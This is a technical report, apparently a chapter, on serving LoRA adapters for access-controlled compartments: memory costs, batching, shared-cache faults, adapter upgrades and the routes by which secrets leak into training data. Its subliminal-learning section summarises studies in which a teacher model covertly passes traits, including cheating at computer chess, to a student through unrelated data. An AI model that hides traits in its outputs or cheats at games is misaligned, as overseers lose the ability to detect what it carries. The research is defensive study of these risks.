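*InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of several open models and their rank-64 adapters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, and each adapter takes up 1.05 gigabytes, which is consistent with an adapter on the MLP blocks alone. With n compartments, the adapter design needs 140 + 1.05n gigabytes, while full copies need 140n. The table gives the same calculation for three models. The Qwen3 model is a mixture of experts, which makes its adapters much larger.

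| Base model | Design | 4 compartments | 15 compartments | 100 compartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Adapters | 17 GB | 19 GB | 37 GB |
| | Full copies | 64 GB | 240 GB | 1,600 GB |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Adapters | 144 GB | 156 GB | 245 GB |
| | Full copies | 560 GB | 2,100 GB | 14,000 GB |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, mixture of experts | Adapters | 85 GB | 153 GB | 678 GB |
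| | Full copies | 240 GB | 900 GB | 6,000 GB |

Suppose the invented laboratory uses the 70-billion-parameter model and trains an adapter for each of the 15 possible sets of clearances. The base model and all 15 adapters fit on two GPUs, the processors that run large models, with 96 gigabytes of memory each. This leaves 36 gigabytes for the cache that the server builds as it reads each query. The cache takes 0.31 gigabytes per 1,024 tokens, so the server can work on about 117 queries of that length at once.

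With 100 adapters, the total exceeds 192 gigabytes, but the server can keep most of them in ordinary memory and load only the ones in use. So two GPUs are enough for 4, 15 or 100 compartments. Full copies need two GPUs each, so the same numbers of compartments would need 8, 30 or 200 GPUs.

These are minimum numbers. If each of 100 compartments had enough users to keep two GPUs busy, the laboratory would need about 200 GPUs with either design. Adapters save the most when there are many compartments and each has few users.

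### How one batch serves several adapters

A GPU generates an answer one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. Reading the weights takes most of the time, so the GPU can process many queries together in little more time than it needs for one. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) timed a single step at 11 milliseconds for one short query and 13 milliseconds for 32. Ordinary batching requires every query to use the same weights, so it can't combine queries to different adapters.

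*Punica* and the S-LoRA system, both from 2023, solved this by splitting the calculation. Each query needs W₀x + B(Ax). W₀ is the same for every query, so the GPU multiplies the whole batch by it in one operation. A specialised program then groups the queries by adapter, multiplies each group by its own A and B, and adds each result to that query's W₀x. If a batch contains 20 queries for the data adapter, 8 for the method adapter and 4 for the chip adapter, the GPU reads the large matrix once and three pairs of small ones.

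The calculation keeps the numbers from different queries separate, but the server relies on a list that matches each query to its adapter. An error in that list could give the data researcher an answer from the method adapter. An auditor should therefore treat this part of the server as access-control software, although its designers wrote it for speed.

On the same GPUs, *Punica* handled 12 times as many requests as earlier systems and added 2 milliseconds per token. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, kept all the adapters in main memory and fetched those the next batch needed. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a single GPU, their server completed 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Speed hardly fell because each batch holds a limited number of queries, and therefore uses a limited number of adapters.

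They compared this with merging each adapter into its own full copy of the model. Five copies on the same GPU completed 2.04 requests a second, and 100 copies didn't fit in memory. Merging was faster only with a single adapter.

### What slows a crowded server

More recent measurements show a larger slowdown when one batch contains many adapters. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) held the batch at 256 queries and raised the number of adapters from 8 to 128. The time per token rose from 22 to 49 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 36 to 80 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

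Much of that time is wasted. vLLM, the widely used serving program they tested, gives each adapter enough work units to handle the whole batch. In a batch of 256 queries, an adapter with ten queries gets 16 units but needs only one, so the other 15 start up and do no work. Matching the units to each adapter's actual queries cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%.

Li and colleagues also tried switching an adapter off partway through an answer and letting the base model finish. Together, the two changes tripled the number of requests per second in the best case, and accuracy fell by about 3% on average. The tests covered mathematics, database queries, and medical and science questions. This shortcut is poorly suited to an adapter that holds secret facts, because the base model can't supply a fact that comes up late in an answer.

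Large adapters also slow down small ones that share their server. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a rank-8 adapter and a rank-128 adapter on one server. The small adapter's slowest responses took 84% longer to start than on a server with only rank-8 adapters, because the GPU program sizes its work for the largest adapter in the batch. Grouping adapters of similar rank on the same servers avoids most of this slowdown, and in their tests it reduced the number of GPUs needed by up to half.

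The slowdown also leaks a little information between compartments. If the chip project has the largest adapter, the data researcher may be able to tell from slow replies when the chip team is busy. An operator can prevent this by giving all the adapters the same rank, though this wastes some memory.

### Larger adapters for mixture-of-experts models

Many current models are mixtures of experts, and their adapters can be large. At a given rank, a LoRA adapter adds proportionally more parameters to a small matrix than to a large one. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the MLP matrices measure 8,192 by 28,672, and a rank-64 adapter adds about 1% to each. The Qwen3 model in the table divides each layer among 128 experts, whose matrices measure only 2,048 by 768, so the same rank adds 11% to each. A single adapter for this model takes up 6.18 gigabytes, so 100 gigabytes of memory can hold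 only 16 of them, compared with 474 for the smaller Llama model.

Users have to wait when a server runs out of memory for adapters. In one *InfiniLoRA* test, 256 adapters for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, shared eight GPUs. When only a small fraction of the adapters fit in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited minutes for their first token, against a target of a quarter of a second.

InfiniLoRA moves the adapters to separate GPUs, which exchange intermediate results with the GPUs that run the base model. On average across five mixture-of-experts models, it handled about three times as many requests within the time limits with the same total number of GPUs. The move alone increased the time for the slowest responses from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds because of the extra communication. The gain came from doing that communication while the base model was still computing, and from loading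 adapters one layer at a time.

The laboratory's four adapters would need only 25 gigabytes on the Qwen3 model, so it wouldn't have this problem, but an agency with hundreds of compartments might. The agency could lower the rank, or put adapters only on the attention blocks, which are much smaller in such models. But Tan and colleagues found that an adapter on the attention blocks stores less than one of the same size on the MLP blocks, so attention-only adapters would hold fewer facts.

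### Full copies with few users

A full model copy occupies its GPUs even when nobody is using it. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this at Alibaba Cloud, which served 779 models on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs, or more than 5,000.

They also give a formula for how many of M models are busy at any moment:

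E[m] = M(1 − e^(−λT))

where λ is the number of requests per second that each model receives and T is the time it takes to answer one. Suppose 100 projects each have their own copy, each project sends one query a minute, and an answer takes 17 seconds. Then λT is 0.28, and about 25 of the 100 copies are busy at a given moment. Most of those are working on a single query when they could handle dozens. All 100 projects together send fewer than two queries a second, which is a light load for one shared server.

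Alibaba's remedy was to let several models take turns on the same GPU, switching between them in the middle of answers. This cut the number of GPUs needed for one group of models from 1,192 to 213. But the system moves different models' weights and cached conversations through the same memory, so an organisation that chose full copies to keep compartments on separate machines would lose that separation by using it.

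### When a site won't share a server

Security officers have reasons to distrust shared servers even when the adapters are separate. A correctly built server never reuses text processed under one adapter for a query to another, but Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that common software did. vLLM keeps adapters apart in each machine's own cache, but large installations often add a second cache that several machines share. The three add-ons they examined for sharing a cache labelled entries by their text and a few general details of the model, and omitted the adapter's name.

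Therefore, when two queries to different adapters began with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, the server loaded numbers computed with one adapter and continued the answer with the other. In one test, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64. No attacker was involved, and the software reported no error. This breaks noninterference between compartments, because the data researcher's answer would depend on the method adapter's weights.

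Song and colleagues fixed the fault by adding the adapter's identity to each label, with no measurable effect on speed. The fix is easy once someone knows about the problem, but a cautious officer may still conclude that similar faults remain and insist on separate servers.

That decision cancels the saving, because if each of the laboratory's four projects runs its own 70-billion-parameter base and adapter, together they need 4 × 141.05 = 564 gigabytes, slightly more than four fully fine-tuned copies. The laboratory keeps the other advantages of adapters, such as a small file to guard and retrain, but its hardware costs the same as it would with full copies. It could compromise by putting the chip project on its own server and letting the other three share one, which takes two base models instead of four.

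According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, American military rules require information up to Secret to stay on a dedicated cloud in an approved facility, connected only to the military's secret network. Within that cloud, software separation between different Secret missions is enough, so one server with several adapters could be acceptable at that level. Program owners may still demand more, and work above Secret follows other policies.

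### Repeated testing and divided learning

Even when variants share a base model, an operator has to test each one before people use it, because training on new material can change unrelated behaviour. Łucki and colleagues, for example, found that fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Training an adapter on project notes might likewise weaken a model's refusals, and testing only the base model wouldn't reveal this.

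With four adapters, the laboratory has five configurations to test if the server runs at most one adapter at a time: each adapter alone and the base model without any. If the server can run any combination, there are 16. An organisation with 100 adapters has 4,950 pairs, far too many to test thoroughly. The testers also need clearance for whatever they test, because a failed test may reveal the secret. Venkatesh and colleagues count managing many separate systems as a major cost of giving each department its own model. Adapters remove the need for extra servers, but someone still has to test and approve each variant.

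Adapters for small compartments have less material to learn from, but this affects recall less than one might expect. In Fleshman and colleagues' experiments, adapters trained on smaller websites tended to predict their pages better, probably because they had more parameters per token. But the test used pages from the training data, so it didn't measure how well the adapters handled new text. Fifty pages of notes may be enough for an adapter to learn a project's facts but far too few for it to learn how the project's engineers approach a new problem.

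Training on all subjects together can help here, because what a model learns from one subject carries over to others. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* credits this effect for some of GRAM's good results on permitted subjects. When the researchers divided the same amount of restricted text among 20 story topics instead of four, performance on permitted topics stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. But GRAM let the shared core learn from restricted text, which a strict compartment can't allow.

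Improvements to one adapter also don't carry over to the others. If the data team corrects a common misunderstanding about how memory limits affect training, the chip adapter won't include the correction. The laboratory could train a shared adapter on such general lessons, but someone with the right clearances would have to check that each lesson contains no secrets. Teams can more easily share better ways of preparing notes for training, because they can describe a method without showing their files.

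Zhang and colleagues, who adjust a model's activations instead of training adapters, object that adapters for each permission are expensive to train and scale poorly when permissions change. This is a good argument against training one adapter per role. Suppose an organisation has ten compartments and 20 roles, and each role may read five compartments. Training one adapter per role would use each compartment's files ten times on average, and changing a role's rights would mean retraining its adapter. Training one adapter per compartment would use each file once, and an administrator could change a role's rights by editing a list.

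The objection still holds when an organisation redraws the compartments themselves, which requires retraining. Activation methods avoid this retraining, but they don't add new knowledge to the model, so they can't replace adapters that do.

### Why an adapter fails on a new base model

An adapter is a correction to one set of weights. Suppose that in the old model, the third number in a layer's activations is large whenever the text is about chips, and the adapter's matrix A has learned to respond to it. The new model's training starts from different random values, so the same signal might end up in the 900th number or spread across hundreds of them. The old A then responds to something else, and the adapter's other matrix, B, adds its correction in the wrong place.

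The mathematics is simple if the new model's activations are just a rotated version of the old ones, x′ = Rx. The adapter that does the same job in the new model is then

R(BA)Rᵀ

instead of BA. Nobody knows R in advance, and real models differ by much more than a rotation.

Sometimes the old adapter won't load on the new base model. In the original Llama series, activations have 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter one, so an adapter matrix with 4,096 columns can't multiply the larger model's activations. The new model may also have a different number of layers, so some adapter matrices have no counterpart.

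An old adapter is more likely to work on a new base model if the new model is the old one with some further training. The weight matrices have the same shapes, and the model probably still encodes most signals the same way. If training changed W₀ to W₀ + D, the server can load the old adapter and get W₀ + D + BA, which may work well when D is small.

### Retraining or converting the adapters

The most reliable remedy is to train new adapters from the original files. Han and colleagues estimated 18.5 chip-hours for their largest run. At that rate, 100 adapters would take 1,850 chip-hours, or just under ten days on eight chips. The estimate is based on the chip's theoretical top speed, so several weeks is a safer estimate. The organisation can reuse the questions and summaries it generated for the old adapters, because they don't depend on the base model.

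When the base model is upgraded, an adapter can't be retrained the usual way if its training data is gone. A cloud provider, for instance, may host a customer's adapter without being allowed to keep the customer's data. *Trans-LoRA* (2024) trains the new adapter on generated data instead. A language model looks at a few examples from the original task and writes many similar ones, and a filter discards those that don't resemble the real data. The old model with its adapter answers the generated questions, and the new adapter trains on those answers. On reasoning, mathematics, coding and exam questions, the new adapters mostly did as well as the old ones or better.

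Other methods convert the adapter's weights directly, without training. *PortLLM* (2024) adds the old adapter to an updated version of the same model. The transferred adapter performed nearly as well as newly trained ones on tasks such as judging sentiment and solving school mathematics problems. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter to directions that the old base uses, then transfers it only to layers of the new model with similar directions. It was tested mainly on image generators. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) also handles models with different shapes, by finding the main directions in both models' weights and calculating the best linear map between them. The conversion takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary GPU, and the converted adapters improved on the new base by up to about 5% on common-sense and science questions.

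These results concern skills, or general knowledge that the new base model largely has already, so they don't show that an adapter's secret facts would survive conversion to that model. In tests by Rakotonirina and colleagues, merging adapters erased most of what they had stored. This suggests that stored facts are easily lost when the weights change, as they do in any approximate conversion.

The *Trans-LoRA* approach is more likely to preserve facts, but only those that the generated questions cover. A generator given a few sample questions about the recipe won't produce one about a chip defect mentioned in a single report. Answers that the old adapter made up would also become training data for the new one. A useful experiment would be to train an adapter on several thousand fictional facts, convert it by each method and count how many the new model still answers correctly.

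The laboratory has its own notes, so it should retrain. If it no longer has the right to keep some of the files, it probably should not carry their contents over to a new model either.

During the changeover, the server has to run both base models because users whose adapters aren't ready still need the old one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that takes another 140 gigabytes or more. The shared caches that Song and colleagues examined can also mix entries from the old and new weights if both versions have the same name. The operator can avoid this by starting with an empty cache under a new name.

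### Upgrades on restricted networks

Classified networks have tended to get new models later than the public. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft put it on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies about 14 months later, in May 2024, and the agencies still had to test and accredit the service. OpenAI released GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, to the public that month.

The delay appears to have shortened since then. Four months after its May 2026 agreements with new suppliers, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work from Claude to other models. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters that the soldiers and analysts who use Maven already had newer versions of ChatGPT. But the switch was a priority for the department's leaders, and routine upgrades may take longer. The Pentagon doesn't routinely say which version of a model runs on which network, so outsiders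 can't measure the current delay precisely.

Accreditation is part of the cost. DoD (2025), a security guide for military cloud users, requires them to choose services that already have a provisional authorisation from the department. That authorisation covers the provider's part of the system, and the military user must secure some of the rest. If a program adds its own adapters, gate and table of clearances, its security staff would presumably have to examine those too.

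When a new base model arrives, an organisation with adapters has to retrain them on the restricted network, where computing power is scarce, and test them with cleared staff. If a new base model arrives every four months and this work takes three, users who need the adapters spend three months out of every four on the previous model. Users who rely on a document library can switch as soon as security staff approve the new model.

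## How compartment secrets reach general training data

Separate adapters protect a secret only if the base model doesn't already contain it. A laboratory that trains its own base models must ensure this again for every new one, because the training data may include code, reports and conversations written since the last model was trained. People and agents with access to the secrets will have written some of that text.

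### From a code comment to the next base model

Suppose the invented laboratory's recipe depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The secret is to raise it a second time when the run is 60% complete. The training engineer, who is cleared for data and method, asks an agent with the same clearances to write a program that orders the training documents. The agent uses the method adapter and writes a good program, but it also adds a helpful comment saying to keep the best documents until after 60%, because the learning rate rises again then.

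The agent saves the program in a repository that the whole data team uses. The leak is small at this point, since few people will read the comment and an administrator can still delete it. Months later, the staff preparing the next base model copy all the internal repositories into the general training data so that the model learns to write code the way the laboratory does. They include the program because nobody has marked it as method material.

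The laboratory then trains new adapters for all four projects on the new base model, and each inherits the comment. The hardware designer, who has never opened a method file, could ask how the learning rate should change during a long run and be told about the second rise. Deleting the method adapter wouldn't help, and the audit that replaces it with random numbers would find nothing wrong, because the answer no longer depends on that adapter. To remove the fact with certainty, the laboratory would have to retrain the base model.

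The model might not learn a fact from one comment, since the adapters in Tan and colleagues' tests stored little of a secret number they were trained on only once. But programmers and coding agents copy useful programs, so the comment could easily be in many places by the time anyone collects the data.

### Logs, test questions and search tools

Chat logs are a more direct route, because both a cleared user's questions and the answers contain secrets. Ratings can make the leak worse. If the method adapter sometimes invents details, the training engineer will rate those answers low and the correct ones high. A shared assistant trained on the highest-rated conversations would then learn the most accurate statements of the recipe.

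Evaluation sets can also leak secrets. To test the method adapter, the team writes questions about the recipe with the correct answers, which together summarize the secret. Adding that file to the general training data leaks it. Using the questions only to choose between finished base models is much safer. Picking the best of eight candidates can reveal at most three bits about the questions, since 2³ = 8. This breaks strict noninterference, but three bits are too few to convey a recipe.

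A shared gate or search program can also learn from queries. If people who search for Heron, the code name in the chip files, usually open documents about cooling, a search program trained on their choices will connect the two. The data researcher who types "Heron" may then see public articles about cooling first. The laboratory can avoid this by using a gate that needs no training, or by training a separate search program for each compartment.

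### What a student model learns from its teacher

The laboratory might use the method adapter to write exercises or explanations for the next base model. In this kind of distillation, the method adapter is the "teacher" and the new base model is the "student". *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if the teacher can recite its proprietary training data, the student is exposed to that data too. Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much the student picks up.

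In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web texts, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match the teacher's probabilities on the same texts. They counted a text as memorised if a model could read 50 tokens of it and produce the next 50 exactly. The student memorised 0.07% of the texts, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained normally. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the normally trained small model had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. A student trained on text the teacher wrote inherited 50 of them.

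Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that student translation models memorised more of the original training data than ordinary models of the same size, although the students never saw that data directly. Exact matches rose by 3.4%, and a measure of how much an attacker could extract rose by 57%.

Borkar and colleagues' student trained on the same texts as its teacher, so their experiment can't show whether a fact reaches a student that has never seen it. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested this with facts that nobody could guess. They had a GPT-2 teacher memorise 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each with an arbitrary label from a list of 1,000. Students then trained on some of the sequences, learning from the probability the teacher gave to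 every possible label. Students that had seen 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences got 21%, 52% and 65% of the remaining labels right, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

A simpler model in the same study shows how this is possible. Suppose a teacher with 1,600 weights has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 2,000 examples. Its raw output for an example x is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

If the student is given x and z, each example provides one equation in the 1,600 unknown weights. With 1,600 examples, it can solve for all the weights and then compute the labels of the other 400. Behrens and Zdeborová found that recovery became almost perfect at about this point. A "yes" or "no" contains far less information than the exact value of z. A laboratory that must distil from a compartment's adapter should therefore at least withhold the probabilities, although written answers can still state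 the recipe outright.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. The researchers instruct the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. The student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal.

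*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a replication in which the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose cats in 2.9% of its answers, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats chose them in 91.1%.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained student models to prefer wolves, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. The students named a wolf in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT named a wolf 98% of the time under the same prompt, but only 1% of the time under a prompt that called it Qwen.

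Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree that subliminal learning requires LoRA. They produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, and also between models with different starting weights, though it was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up more biased than every control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is also possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

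Cloud and colleagues studied behavioural traits, which are quite unlike a secret recipe. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the method to skills and hidden rules. For their hardest test, they trained the teacher to imitate a small neural network whose random weights no model could have known in advance. They then trained the student on word lists and ordinary answers, with all digits and related terms removed.

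| What the teacher passed on | Data the student saw | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Ordinary answers | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name | Numbers | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating at computer chess | Numbers | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |
| Imitating a random network (share of variation explained) | Word lists and ordinary answers | – | 0.38 | 0.92 |

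The random network is the closest of these to a secret, but the student learned it only from the teacher's probabilities. When trained on the teacher's written text alone, the student learned the format of the answers and nothing about the network. The rule about French did pass through written numbers, but this took 50 times as many examples.

None of these studies tested whether a particular fact, such as the second rise at 60%, can pass through unrelated text. The evidence suggests that the risk is small for a base model trained from fresh random weights. It could be larger if the method adapter writes exercises for the data adapter, because both start from the same base model. The laboratory should avoid that even if a reviewer finds nothing secret in the exercises.

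### What vendors and governments promise

An organisation that uses an outside company's model also depends on that company not to train on its data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar it from training models on what business customers submit or on the answers they receive, but let it use any feedback they choose to give. Its *Service Specific Terms* let customers join a programme that allows training on their data. For models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", these terms also let it keep inputs and outputs for safety reviews, even if it had agreed with the customer not to retain them. Keeping this data creates another copy of the secrets, even though it isn't training.

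Consumer accounts have different terms. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises such agreements, Anthropic can train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Even then, it can use feedback and chats flagged for safety review. An engineer who pastes project notes into a personal account therefore loses the protection of the employer's contract.

In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI promises not to train its "public or commercial models" on data from the Pentagon's unclassified service. That wording doesn't cover models built only for the government, such as the ones the Pentagon discussed training on classified data. Fortune (2026) described the promise as covering OpenAI's models in general. 凤凰网's *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026), a Chinese news item that cites the Pentagon's website, reports that xAI won't train on government data either.

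In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies that their contracts should bar vendors from training on agency data without explicit consent, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the memo excludes the intelligence community and AI embedded in common commercial products.

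The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, proposed a stricter contract clause in June 2026. It would prohibit training models on government data and require notice of security incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the obligations would also apply to developers who are not party to the main contract. But the clause would apply only to GSA contracts, as the law firm PilieroMazza points out.

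A customer can rarely inspect a vendor's training data to check such a promise. If a vendor breaks it, a regulator may order the company to delete the resulting models, as the FTC did with Everalbum, but by then other people may have used them. The promises also don't cover a customer's own mistakes. In the code comment example, the laboratory trained on its own files and didn't break anyone's terms.

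### What each defence misses

Labels that follow an agent's outputs would have kept the program out of the data team's repository. But the label is lost when a person reads an answer and retypes the idea. Labels also fail when a reviewer lowers the label on a program that looks harmless, and a remark about document order looks harmless to someone who doesn't know the recipe.

Separate logs keep each compartment's conversations, ratings and test results under its own access rules, so staff can use them only to improve that compartment's adapter. This prevents secrets from reaching general training data through chat logs if users work in the right session. The training engineer may still paste part of the recipe into the bare base model to ask a general programming question, and the server would record that conversation in the general log.

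Filters search the general collection for secret material before training. A list of code names and exact phrases is easy to apply but misses paraphrases. An operator could instead use the *SecureLLM* check, which measures whether a compartment's adapter makes a text easier to predict. But even a very accurate filter would raise many false alarms in a large collection. Suppose 100 of ten million documents contain part of the recipe, and the filter catches 98% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would miss two of the 100 and wrongly flag about 200,000 others, which only people cleared for the method project could review.

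Borkar and colleagues tested a different filter. They removed the 706 texts that a student model had memorised and trained a new student without them. The new student memorised only four texts. They could also predict, before training a student, which texts it would memorise. But such texts were unusually repetitive or predictable, which a secret recipe probably isn't.

Filters that check meaning don't stop subliminal learning, since the number lists in those experiments had already passed one. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in their Pythia models. Other researchers have had more success by comparing models. According to Nief and colleagues, one group eliminated the effect by skipping the tokens on which teacher and student would have predicted differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic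 Distillation* (2026) reports a signal in the training updates that might help auditors, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the student's LoRA weights. These methods target traits, so they may not find a stored fact.

Planted marker texts, often called canaries, help an organisation detect a leak. The method team could put an invented sentence in its notes and later test the base model for it. If someone copies a whole folder into the training collection, the marker goes with it, and a search for the exact sentence can catch the folder before training. Markers work less well when the leak passes through another model's writing. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on film reviews or news articles containing planted texts, then used it to generate new reviews or articles. They tried to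 tell from the generated texts alone which planted texts had been in the training data. Given one planted text that had been included and one that hadn't, their best method picked the included one 71% of the time for reviews and 66% for news, where chance is 50%.

A marker had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as detectable in the generated text as in the model. Strings of unlikely words, which a model memorises well, were especially poor markers because the model rarely repeated them in ordinary text. Meeus and colleagues had better results with markers that began like a normal review or article and ended strangely. No marker would have caught the code comment, though, because the agent passed on a fact from the notes without copying any of their sentences.

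Because all these defences miss something, the laboratory should keep internal text out of the general collection unless someone cleared for the relevant projects has approved it. This would slow the preparation of each new base model, and reviewers would still make mistakes. For its most valuable secrets, the laboratory could use a base model whose training data ends before the project began. Such a model might still work out the recipe from public research, but it can't have learned it from the project's files. But the longer the project lasts, the more outdated its base model becomes.
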